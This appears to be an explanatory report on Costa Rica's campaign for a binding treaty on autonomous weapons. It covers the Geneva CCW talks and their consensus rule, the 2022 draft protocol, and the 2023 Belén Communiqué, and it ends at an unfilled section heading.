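# Costa Rica's diplomacy for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

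## What Costa Rica wants and where such a treaty can be made

Costa Rica is a Central American republic of about five million people that has no army. Its diplomats have worked for international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and they want a treaty that bans systems people cannot meaningfully control and limits the rest. No such treaty exists. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, but they had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty when their latest conference closed there on 21 November 2026.

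### Autonomous weapons and binding law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. One example is the Harpy, a small Israeli drone that carries a warhead and has been in service since the 1990s. Its crew launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles until it detects a radar signal that matches a type stored in its memory, then dives into the source. The crew choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar or the moment of attack, and they may not know who is near the radar when the drone hits. A drone whose pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen and fires at it is a remote-controlled weapon, however much software helps to fly it.

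Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016) recorded general agreement at a Geneva meeting that April that autonomous weapons did not exist. Israel, Russia and the United States were among the states that said so. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes them as "already a reality". Technology advanced a long way in those ten years, but part of the difference is in how the weapons are defined. The Harpy already met the definition above in 2016, and governments then seem to have meant something more independent.

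A legally binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol attached to a treaty, that obliges the states that join it. A state that breaks it violates international law, and other states can hold it responsible. A political declaration creates no such duty, so a government can endorse it and later drop it without breaking any law. Costa Rica wants a binding instrument for autonomous weapons, though it does not oppose political declarations in general. In October 2025 its UN ambassador, Chan-Valverde (2025), invited states to a conference on a declaration about explosive weapons in populated areas.

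Campaigners share Costa Rica's preference for a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) grants that declarations and codes of conduct have value but holds them insufficient on their own. By 2022 a group led by the United States had proposed a set of "principles and best practices", and Britain had proposed a manual on existing law. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) objects that documents of this kind would legitimise any autonomous weapon whose makers followed the guidelines. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, so it is a party to the dispute. A declaration, however, is quick to agree and may attract armed forces that would refuse a treaty.

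### Costa Rica's position

Costa Rica first spoke on the subject on 29 October 2013, in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. It feared that growing autonomy would worsen the problems of armed drones, and it asked states to consider national moratoria and to "discuss eventual prohibition", according to extracts in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013). It did not call for a ban until 11 April 2016, when its delegate said in Geneva that "these weapons should be prohibited before they are built", as blinding lasers had been. Pakistan had been the first to call for a ban, and by the end of that week Wareham counted 14 states in favour of one, five of which, including Costa Rica, were new.

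Costa Rica set out its position most fully on 24 May 2024, in a reply to the UN Secretary-General, who had asked governments for their views and published them in report A/79/88. The reply advocates the "complete prohibition" of autonomous weapon systems that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Treaty supporters use "meaningful human control" for the degree of human judgement and ability to intervene that they want people to keep over any use of force. States disagree about exactly what the phrase covers, and the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Costa Rica's ban would include systems with functions that nobody can predict, explain, understand or track. A system that learned to recognise targets in ways its makers could not explain would seem to be banned even if a person could switch it off.

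Other systems would remain lawful but regulated. Their users would have to be able to adjust targets to the surroundings, switch the system off and restrict its autonomy. The treaty would regulate the choice of targets, with limits on time and place, and require that someone be able to explain afterwards what the system did and why.

Costa Rica's reply is imprecise in two places. It opens by referring to an instrument "to prohibit autonomous weapons systems", without qualification, though everything after that points to the narrower scheme. It also lists the elements of human control without specifying how much control is required. Negotiators would have to decide whether a Harpy crew who set the search area and the type of radar have exercised enough. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. Costa Rica calls it unacceptable to delegate life-and-death decisions to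 autonomous weapons, but its list of prohibitions has no separate entry for weapons aimed at people.

Costa Rica doubts that weapons without human judgement can comply with the law of war or human rights law, because machines have a limited ability to judge a situation in context as a person would. It also fears that no one would be held accountable for what such weapons do. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Costa Rica raised this concern again in May 2025, alongside Austria, El Salvador and Guatemala. It explained that a court can hardly convict operators for the unpredictable act of a machine they do not understand, and that programmers and developers are hard to hold liable in civil suits. In its 2024 reply, Costa Rica added that biased systems could discriminate against historically vulnerable groups, and that war without soldiers at risk could provoke more conflict and feed an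 arms race.

Costa Rica also argues that criminal groups could acquire these weapons and use them to guard drug shipments, hold territory and attack police and emergency crews. It expects hackers to take an interest too. This is an ordinary security concern for a country without an army on a continent with powerful cartels, though a state with a large arms industry would probably not have described it this way.

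In its reply, Costa Rica also explains that it avoids the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", common in UN documents, because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, not on its design. China disagrees, arguing in the same UN report that dropping lethality would blur the subject and stall the talks. A treaty confined to "lethal" systems could be much narrower than the one Costa Rica wants.

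Costa Rica abolished its army in December 1948, after a civil war earlier that year, and its 1949 constitution rules out a permanent one. In the 2024 reply it calls itself a "neutral country and unarmed democracy". It was one of the seven states that drafted the General Assembly resolutions behind the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. In 2017 Elayne Whyte Gómez, its ambassador in Geneva, presided over the UN conference that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Human Rights Watch names Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, not Costa Rica, as the core group that built support in their regions, but presiding gave Costa Rican diplomats direct experience of completing a weapons treaty that the main military powers opposed.

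### The Geneva convention and its consensus rule

Where states negotiate a treaty determines who can block it. So far, most of the work has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty. Its rules on particular weapons are in five separate protocols, and parties do not all join the same ones. The CCW has 128 parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts has met under the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons. Despite its name, it is a meeting of government delegations. Every party may attend, and by long practice so may other states and non-governmental organisations.

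The CCW decides by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection", so one party can block what all the others want. At the end of 2021, most parties favoured a binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol, and the group received a mandate only to "consider proposals" and work out possible measures. In March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. Delegates spent two of the five meeting days on procedure and the other three in closed informal sessions.

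In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that no party had to concede that the result would be a treaty. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), but the consensus rule still applied. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" at the November conference.

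Costa Rica formally has the same veto in the CCW as Russia, but it is worth little. As Human Rights Watch points out, a small state that blocks alone risks alienating allies it needs, while a great power can usually block without hesitation. Human Rights Watch also faults the CCW for setting no deadlines.

The main reason for staying in the CCW is its membership. The United States argued in 2013 that it brings together states "with diverse national security concerns", including those that are building autonomy into their weapons, and Britain and France also wanted the subject there. China wrote in 2024 that a hasty move to another forum could widen differences and undo what the parties had agreed. The CCW has also once banned a weapon before its use had spread, as Costa Rica wants for autonomous weapons. Its fourth protocol prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, and the ICRC was still citing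 that success in June 2026 when it urged states to negotiate a new protocol. The CCW did less well on landmines, producing only a weak amended protocol in 1996, and on cluster munitions, where its parties could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a binding instrument. It has now spent twelve years on autonomous weapons without opening negotiations.

### A vote in the General Assembly

All 193 members of the United Nations sit in the General Assembly, and none has a veto there. The Assembly can convene a negotiating conference by resolution, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, with 123 states in favour. That conference met for one week in March 2017 and three more in June and July, and it adopted the treaty about seven months after the Assembly's vote. The whole process took longer, because a series of international conferences in 2013 and 2014 and then a UN working group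 had already done preparatory work.

Decisions on substance required a two-thirds majority. The Netherlands voted against the final text and one state abstained. Under the CCW's consensus rule, that single objection could have stopped the treaty. Critics object to this method because the nuclear-armed states stayed away. Campaigners complain that they and the ICRC were shut out of the closed meetings where negotiators settled the wording.

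Some CCW parties also raised a diplomatic objection, telling Human Rights Watch in private that opening a second process would look like bad faith towards the one they had been supporting. Human Rights Watch answers in part that the guiding principles the parties adopted in 2019 call the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the issue, and that "an" leaves room for others.

### A conference outside the United Nations

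The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions each began when a government lost patience with the CCW. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the states meeting in Ottawa to return by the end of 1997 and sign a ban. Fourteen months later, 121 states signed. Norway announced its own process on the last day of the failed 2006 CCW conference. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed an opening declaration in Oslo, and 15 months later 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

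The organisers of both conferences let a state negotiate the final text only if it had first endorsed a declaration committing it to the goal. For landmines, a state that would not endorse the declaration could attend as an observer. Both conferences could decide by a two-thirds vote, but neither needed to, because the possibility of a vote kept delegations bargaining. Canada and Norway each had a core group of states to share the work, and Norway ran a fund to help poorer countries take part. Costa Rica could host a meeting or two, but it would need richer partners to run a whole process.

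Treaties negotiated outside the UN can attract more parties than UN treaties, although some states doubt that they have the same authority. In 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, compared with 126 for the CCW. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary of both the Mine Ban Treaty and the cluster munition treaty.

### A treaty without the military powers

A more serious difficulty with any route around the consensus rule is that a treaty binds only the states that join. China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were investing heavily in autonomous weapons when Human Rights Watch surveyed them in 2020. If most of them stayed out, the treaty would bind few of the states that build these weapons. China, Russia and the United States have never joined the bans on landmines or cluster munitions.

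Human Rights Watch replies that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon even among states that have not joined it. It reports that many of the 47 non-member countries with cluster munitions were phasing them out. It adds that producers do not always stay away from negotiations, since two-thirds of the producers and users of cluster munitions took part in the Oslo talks. The CCW does not bind the big powers either, as long as they can block it from adopting anything.

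That last point is hard to answer. The argument from stigma is weaker than it was in 2022. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, and Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Stigma also worked against weapons that anyone could recognise in a field or a photograph, whereas a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. The objection applies to Costa Rica's own case too, because a treaty that the main producers ignored would do less to keep these weapons from the criminal groups it worries about. Such a treaty might still give Latin American states common rules on production and transfer, though the campaign wants more than that.

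Costa Rica has not tied itself to one forum. By 2024 it had helped propose a draft protocol in Geneva and been part of the core group behind a General Assembly resolution. In its reply that year it asked for a mandate to negotiate "within the framework of the United Nations". That wording fits a CCW protocol and a conference called by the Assembly equally well, but it fits badly with the Ottawa and Oslo model of negotiating outside the UN.

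## Drafting a treaty text for the Geneva talks

Costa Rica did its main drafting work in the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2022 it co-sponsored three papers there, the last a complete draft treaty, and in 2023 it co-sponsored a revised draft. The central prohibition in the 2022 draft is weaker than the sponsors described, largely because of the word "and".

### From a roadmap to a draft protocol

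The partnership predated the papers. By September 2021, Costa Rica belonged to an informal "Group of 10" with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the group wanted a new CCW protocol to ban fully autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons aimed at people, and systems too unpredictable or opaque to oversee.

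In March 2022 Costa Rica and a partly different set of partners, Argentina and eight other states, tabled the *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Under this plan, the experts would first record what delegations already agreed on, then develop those points in a report, and finally recommend a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

A larger coalition formed in April around Argentina and 22 other states' *Working paper* (2022), which followed what diplomats call the two-tier approach. Its sponsors would prohibit autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements and regulate the rest, for example by limiting the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use. They ask for "multilaterally agreed rules" but never use the words "legally binding", which may be why several European states could sign the paper.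 In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute nonetheless counts it among the papers that call for a binding instrument.

The full treaty text followed in July, with eight sponsors according to *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute. There were eleven by 9 August, the date on the official version, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists fourteen for the May 2023 revision.

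| Paper | First tabled | Sponsors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roadmap | March 2022 | Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, Panama, Philippines, Sierra Leone, Uruguay |
| Working paper | April 2022 | The ten above, with Austria, Belgium, Chile, Ecuador, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Malta, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Sri Lanka, Switzerland |
| Draft Protocol VI | July 2022 | Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay, with Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone |
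| Revised draft | May 2023 | The eleven above, with Colombia, Palestine, Peru |

The Philippines was the most visible advocate of the draft. Its Mission to the UN in Geneva announced the text to the press in *Philippines, like-minded states propose draft treaty on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), which presented it as joint work and named no leader. Philippine diplomats then promoted the draft in New York that October and explained its articles in Geneva the following March. Costa Rica was one of the drafters, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it led them.

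### What the draft would require

*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), by Argentina and ten other states, is three pages long, has seven articles, and would have become the CCW's sixth protocol. Article 1 applies the text to "all emerging technologies in the area of autonomous weapon systems" and protects peaceful uses of artificial intelligence.

Article 2 defines an autonomous weapon system as one with autonomy in its "critical functions of selecting, targeting, and engaging to apply force without human intervention". The sponsors left lethality out of the definition, as Costa Rica prefers. They defined meaningful human control as a threshold with two parts. People must apply enough judgement to preserve human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability in decisions about using a weapon. Operators must also be able to supervise the weapon, intervene, and abort its operation. The second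 part is verifiable, since an inspector could check whether a crew can call a weapon off. The first part is much harder to apply, because Article 2 lists what human judgement must preserve but does not specify how much judgement is enough.

Article 3 first prohibits developing, producing, possessing, acquiring, deploying, transferring and using the banned systems. It then sets out states' duties. They must keep meaningful human control throughout the life cycle of any weapon with autonomy, and ensure that weapons do not cause lasting environmental damage. They must also write rules for registering, tracking and analysing autonomous weapons, so that investigators can trace responsibility through the chain of command and to the makers. The registers would be national, as the draft does not create an international one.

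The remaining duty bars weapons from depending on any data set that "can perpetuate or amplify social biases", and the draft names gender and race as examples. Software trained mainly on images of one population may misjudge people from another. The Group of 10 had argued in 2021 that developers would also build their own cultural assumptions into the algorithms. Taken literally, the duty is nearly impossible to meet, since hardly anyone could certify that a large data set about people *cannot* amplify a bias. The Roadmap had only called on states to recognise the need to address such risks. In 2024 Costa Rica co-sponsored a separate working paper on bias.

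Article 4 deals with weapon reviews, in which a government decides whether a new weapon is lawful. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to carry out these reviews. The draft would explicitly cover modifications to existing weapons, including changes that result from self-learning, so a system that kept learning after approval might need another review. States would also have to be transparent about "all aspects" of development, which few defence ministries would accept. Sharing good practice on reviews would remain voluntary.

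Article 5 requires risk assessments, protection against hacking and false data, and measures to keep the weapons from non-state actors. It mentions terrorist groups, but the wording is broad enough to cover the drug cartels that concern Costa Rica.

The enforcement provisions are weak. Under Article 6, each state would prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under its control, and states would consult one another about problems of interpretation. Article 7 adds an annual conference and annual reports, which the CCW's small secretariat would circulate. The draft assigns nobody to check the reports and has no inspections, complaints procedure or penalties. This is a serious gap because a permitted weapon and a banned one may differ only in a software setting.

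### Testing the prohibition on one weapon

As written, Article 3 bans a weapon only if it meets two conditions. Its autonomous functions must be designed for attacks "outside meaningful human control", and its use must fail to comply with the principles of international humanitarian law (the law of war) "or the dictates of public conscience".

Suppose an army builds a loitering munition, a drone that circles like the Harpy but attacks soldiers instead of radars. Its crew send it over a stretch of front line that civilians have left. The software selects which soldiers to attack, and it reliably distinguishes them from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Nobody can recall the drone after launch.

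This munition meets the first condition, because its operators can neither supervise nor abort the attack. The second is harder to establish, because the munition can distinguish soldiers from civilians, its warhead causes no unnecessary suffering, and there are no civilians nearby for the attack to harm disproportionately. The only remaining ground is public conscience, a phrase from the Martens clause, which protects people in situations that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch argues that such weapons are contrary to public conscience, citing opinion surveys and appeals by Nobel laureates, faith leaders and AI experts. The army that built the munition would presumably disagree, and the draft gives no one authority to settle the dispute.

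The duty to keep meaningful human control, in the next section of Article 3, applies more clearly to the munition. It has no second condition, and it refers to "remote or controlled deactivation", so fielding a weapon that nobody can recall would breach it. The army could respond by adding a radio link and an abort button, but the software would still choose the victims, and a soldier watching a dozen of these drones might have only a few seconds to object. Article 2 doesn't settle whether that is enough human judgement.

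The sponsors probably meant "or" rather than "and". The Philippine Mission's press release described a ban on weapons that humans cannot control, and added that the ban "also covers" weapons that break humanitarian law. In the Philippines' *Statement* (2023) to the March session, the delegate Jonelle Domingo explained that the ban based on meaningful human control was essentially meant for systems that are not predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, or that cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. Anand and Puscas also treat lack of control as a separate ground for prohibition. But treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, and a government that wanted such a weapon would rely on the "and". China's paper of July 2022 had the same defect in a stronger form. It listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons, including indiscriminate killing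 and the impossibility of stopping the weapon, and called for a ban on weapons with all five.

The Roadmap also joins its two conditions with "and", but its first condition is looser. It covers attacks "outside a responsible chain of human command and control". A commander who orders the launch of the munition is part of such a chain, even if nobody can recall the munition after launch, so the Roadmap's prohibition would not cover the weapon at all. France and Germany had used almost the same wording in 2021, in an outline that accepted letting machines make some of the decisions in identifying a target. The sponsors replaced that wording with a more demanding test in the protocol.

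In the 2022 draft protocol, they also gave up a test that appears elsewhere in the Roadmap. Under that test, a weapon is outside meaningful human control "by definition" if its operator relies on it to select and attack targets with lethal force and the targets have not been identified before activation. That would cover the munition with or without an abort button, and arguably the Harpy too.

The draft does not include the Group of 10's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although eight of those ten states sponsored it. The ICRC (2026) repeated its call for such a ban in a paper for the experts' final session. Under that ban, an autonomous munition that targets soldiers would be illegal however well it recognised them, and its legality would not depend on arguments about public conscience or the quality of its abort button.

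### Whether existing law is enough

The draft did not interest governments that saw no need for new law, a position India, Russia and the United States had taken in 2021. Anand and Puscas found that every proposal of 2022 accepted that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and these governments could start from that point. Humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions, whatever the weapon. On this view, a treaty against unlawful autonomous weapons would mostly repeat existing law, and governments would do better to work out how to apply it. The head of the American delegation added that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the content of the rules before deciding whether they need a treaty.

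The Roadmap's sponsors answered that the risks required new binding rules, and that developing the law of war is one of the CCW's stated purposes. States close to them added further arguments. Chile and Mexico pointed out that the rules on distinction and proportionality date from a time when people made the value judgements at the moment of using force. With a munition that circles for hours, a commander has to make those judgements in advance, about people who may not have arrived yet. Ecuador said it was unclear how the law applied to these weapons. Human Rights Watch sees the disagreement itself as a reason to make new law, and cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted while still disagreeing about whether such lasers were already illegal.

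Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom goes further in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* (2023), calling the opposing case circular. Its supporters say existing law is sufficient, but also that this law does not inherently prohibit autonomous weapons because it does not mention them. The criticism seems unfair, because a government can consistently hold that some autonomous weapons are lawful and should remain so.

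The two sides differ over the hypothetical munition, whose use existing law would probably allow. An American lawyer could regard that as the right result, but many of the treaty's supporters see it as the reason to have a treaty. Uncertainty about the law is a weaker argument for one, since a good manual could remove much of it. Domingo made the stronger case in March 2023, when he told the experts that in decisions over life or death, ethics "transcend the narrow prisms of codified legal rules". Acting on that argument would mean banning some weapons that the law of war otherwise permits. Because of its "and", Article 3 bans such a weapon only if its use offends public conscience. Beyond that, it adds a ban on making, owning and trading weapons that nobody could lawfully use anyway.

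### The rival text and two thin reports

The draft protocol reached the experts at a bad time, after Russia had kept the March 2022 session from meeting formally. In July, Russia repeatedly raised procedural objections, often about the participation of civil society, and Cuba and India sometimes joined in. Boulanin found that these objections significantly reduced the time for detailed discussion of the proposals. In its own paper, Russia held that humanitarian law applied in full and insisted that no definition should limit technological progress.

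The chair, Flávio Damico of Brazil, had put points of agreement about limits, human control and state responsibility into his draft report, but most of them were gone by the time the experts adopted it. The adopted report kept a recommendation to "intensify" consideration of the proposals in 2023. Article 36, a British campaign group, blamed Russia for an effective veto in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022).

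The United States and its partners took part more constructively. In March 2023, the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea offered their own text, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*, and Poland joined a later version. The draft looks like a treaty, with a preamble and seven articles. Under it, armies must not design autonomous weapons to attack civilians, and must be able to anticipate and control the weapons' effects as the law requires. It also calls for testing, legal reviews, training and a responsible chain of command. Article 7, however, provides that the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation".

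These articles could permit the loitering munition. Commanders must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, so they need not choose the individual soldiers. The weapon must be reliable enough for the circumstances. Commanders or designers should consider precautions such as limiting the area and duration of its operation and monitoring it while it operates, but the articles contain no general requirement that a person be able to stop it.

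The Philippines tried to connect the two approaches. Domingo argued that Article 5 of the draft protocol could establish a general legal duty to reduce risks, with the good practices that the United States and its partners had proposed in 2022 as guidance on fulfilling it. The Philippine Mission had earlier suggested putting voluntary measures in an annex to a protocol. The offer was sensible for risk assessments and training, where the texts were close, but it did not address the main obstacle, which was that the United States and Russia both opposed any protocol.

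In May 2023 the sponsors submitted their revision. Medeiros and Poty (2023) write in *The CCW Review Process Within Arms-Producers and Non-Producers* that it kept the provisions on transparency, weapon reviews and risk assessment, and included "additional regulatory measures and mechanisms" to ensure that users comply with humanitarian law and remain accountable. The 2022 draft had no direct counterpart to this duty. Their summary does not show whether the two conditions of the prohibition were still joined by "and".

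The May session produced somewhat more than the one before. Germany and others (2023) opened it with a statement for 52 states, including Britain, the Philippines, the United States and Uruguay, that called for "tangible outcomes". In Acheson's account, the final report went little beyond a duty to comply with existing law, with vague suggestions such as limiting the types of target and no mention of a ban on targeting people. The ICRC (2023) was less dismissive and saw a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits that could become the basis for new rules if states made them more specific.

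The experts never adopted the sponsors' central term, the "meaningful human control" of the draft protocol. The Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025), a later compilation of possible treaty elements, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That is closer to the Roadmap, which in one paragraph called "context-based human judgement and control" essential.

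## Winning regional support: the 2023 conference and the Belén Communiqué

Seven of the eleven states behind Draft Protocol VI were Latin American, but they did not include Brazil, Mexico or any Caribbean island state. In February 2023 Costa Rica invited the whole region to a conference on autonomous weapons. The conference produced the Belén Communiqué, in which 33 Latin American and Caribbean states backed the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. The communiqué is far less specific than the draft protocol, which is probably one reason so many governments could accept it.

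### Why Costa Rica called a regional meeting

The Geneva talks had achieved little in 2022. On 20 February 2023, three days before the conference, the experts' chair, Flávio Damico, consulted delegations online about their March session. Varella (2023), in *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation*, recorded that Uruguay hoped for more than a procedural report this time, while Russia urged delegations to compromise. Varella, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, recalled that Russia itself had prevented the experts from meeting formally in 2022.

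Russia would have no veto at a regional conference. In *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law*, UNA-UK, a British association that works with the Stop Killer Robots campaign, praised Costa Rica's "bold move" to convene states outside the "consensus-bound CCW".

The meeting also gave a voice to countries that had little say in Geneva. Several Caribbean states had not joined the CCW, so they could attend the experts' meetings only as observers, with no part in decisions. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), by the campaign group Article 36, counts their inclusion among the main gains of the conference.

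### The conference of 23 and 24 February

Before the regional conference, Stop Killer Robots held its fourth global meeting, the "Digital Dehumanisation Conference", from 20 to 22 February 2023 (Reaching Critical Will, *February 2023 E-News*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) counted 68 campaigners from 29 countries. Christian Guillermet-Fernández, Costa Rica's vice minister of multilateral affairs, told the closing session that "we cannot wait any longer."

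The government ran the intergovernmental conference with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation. It took place in Belén, in the province of Heredia near San José. *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, a notice from the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, described it as the first of its kind in the region.

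*Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, lists thirteen states from outside the region that sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Two of these states were among the treaty's main opponents, and as observers they could follow the discussion but not block the outcome.

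Most of the prominent speakers wanted binding rules, including Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the president of the ICRC. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, also attended. *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (Docherty, 2023) concentrated on weapons that target people and weapons that apply force without meaningful human control. The Philippines hoped for a declaration that would prompt action worldwide. Its delegation accepted voluntary norms only as a step towards binding ones, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*.

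The key sentence of the communiqué was probably circulating before the final session. Andina's *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons*, published on the second morning of the conference, reported that Peru sought the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument "with prohibitions and regulations", the same words that appear in the communiqué.

### What the states agreed, and what they left out

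The communiqué begins from the concern that new technologies "raise new questions about the role of humans in warfare". The region's states call it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", a term that the experts in Geneva avoided. Their aim is to prevent further dehumanisation of war and to ensure that individuals are accountable and states responsible.

The states also took a side in the dispute over whether existing law is sufficient. They cite humanitarian law, human rights law, the UN Charter and the Martens clause, but also call for "developing and strengthening the international legal framework", a phrase that a government satisfied with the present rules would have had trouble accepting.

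The states then make four commitments in the communiqué, which The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* paraphrases. The main one is to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty that would prohibit some forms of autonomy in weapons and regulate others. The states also promise to work towards common positions and to cooperate with international organisations, civil society and academics. Finally, they will keep talking among themselves to develop recommendations they could promote in the CCW and "other multilateral fora".

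Those three words attracted a lot of attention. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums" beyond the CCW. The communiqué doesn't go that far. It uses the phrase in a promise of further discussion, about recommendations that are only "possible", and it names the CCW first. Docherty and Wareham, who wanted states to leave the CCW, acknowledged in Just Security that the communiqué does not specify where negotiations should take place. They reported that Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed action elsewhere, especially in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Other governments in the region still favoured Geneva, so naming a forum might have lost Costa Rica some support.

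The communiqué also sets no timetable, despite the word "urgent", and does not define the weapons that a treaty would ban. UNA-UK thought the call for both prohibitions and regulations suggested that the 33 states wanted to ban systems that target humans, but this reads a good deal into the text. A government could endorse every line and still argue that the loitering munition discussed earlier, which selects soldiers and cannot be recalled, should be lawful in some circumstances. Cuba, which had sometimes joined Russia's procedural objections in 2022, was able to take part alongside the sponsors of Draft Protocol VI.

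The communiqué is itself a political statement and binds no one.

### How many states endorsed it

News reports, including The Tico Times' *Latin America Warns of the Urgent Need for Autonomous Weapons Legislation* (2023), usually put the number of states at 33. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International wrote "more than 30", and some sources give 32.

The most likely explanation is that some endorsing states did not attend. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, a statement by New Zealand campaigners, lists 29 Latin American and Caribbean participants but attributes the call to 33 states. The region has 33 independent states, which leaves Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis as the four that endorsed without attending.

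A later figure is consistent with 33 endorsements. In November 2023 Costa Rica referred to 36 states that had endorsed either the Belén Communiqué or a similar text from an Ibero-American summit, or both. The region's 33 states plus Andorra, Portugal and Spain make 36. The total would also be 36 if only 32 states had endorsed the communiqué and the missing one was Nicaragua, which belongs to the Ibero-American group and would have been counted through the summit text. Thirty-three is the best-supported number, and the remaining doubt has little political importance, because the summit text covered Nicaragua and the other three absentees belong to the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), which called for a binding instrument that September.

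### Two rival texts from the week before

Eight days before the communiqué, governments had issued two other statements on military artificial intelligence.

| | US political declaration | Hague call to action | Belén Communiqué |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date in 2023 | 16 February | 16 February | 24 February |
| Origin | US State Department | Conference hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea | Conference hosted by Costa Rica |
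| Support by March 2023 | No endorsing states announced | 57 countries, by the Dutch list | 33 states |
| Subject | Military AI and autonomy | Military AI | Autonomy in weapons |
| Approach | Voluntary guidelines | Responsible use, without new treaty law | Binding prohibitions and regulations |

The Hague text warns that armed forces that adopt AI too slowly may be at a military disadvantage, and that those that adopt it without enough testing may cause inadvertent harm. The Belén states have no comparable concern about falling behind. Docherty and Wareham judged their communiqué "significantly stronger" than the American and Dutch texts, which they said accept the development of autonomous weapons as long as it complies with existing law, processes and ethical principles. They judged all three against the treaty they campaign for. The American and Dutch initiatives also covered military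 uses of AI unrelated to selecting targets.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign complained that the two texts offered "vague and incoherent visions" without clear limits on development and use. The Belén Communiqué also lacks such limits, but it commits its supporters to seeking them in law.

The US State Department released a version of its declaration that November, according to Arms Control Today's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*. The declaration accepts battlefield uses that comply with international law and remain "within a responsible human chain of command and control". The endorsing states later met in Maryland and agreed to form working groups. In Arms Control Today's *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, US official Mallory Stewart defended the meetings as a way to share lessons and help states carry out the measures. The Belén states had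 promised further discussions but set up no comparably regular process.

### From Santo Domingo to Port of Spain

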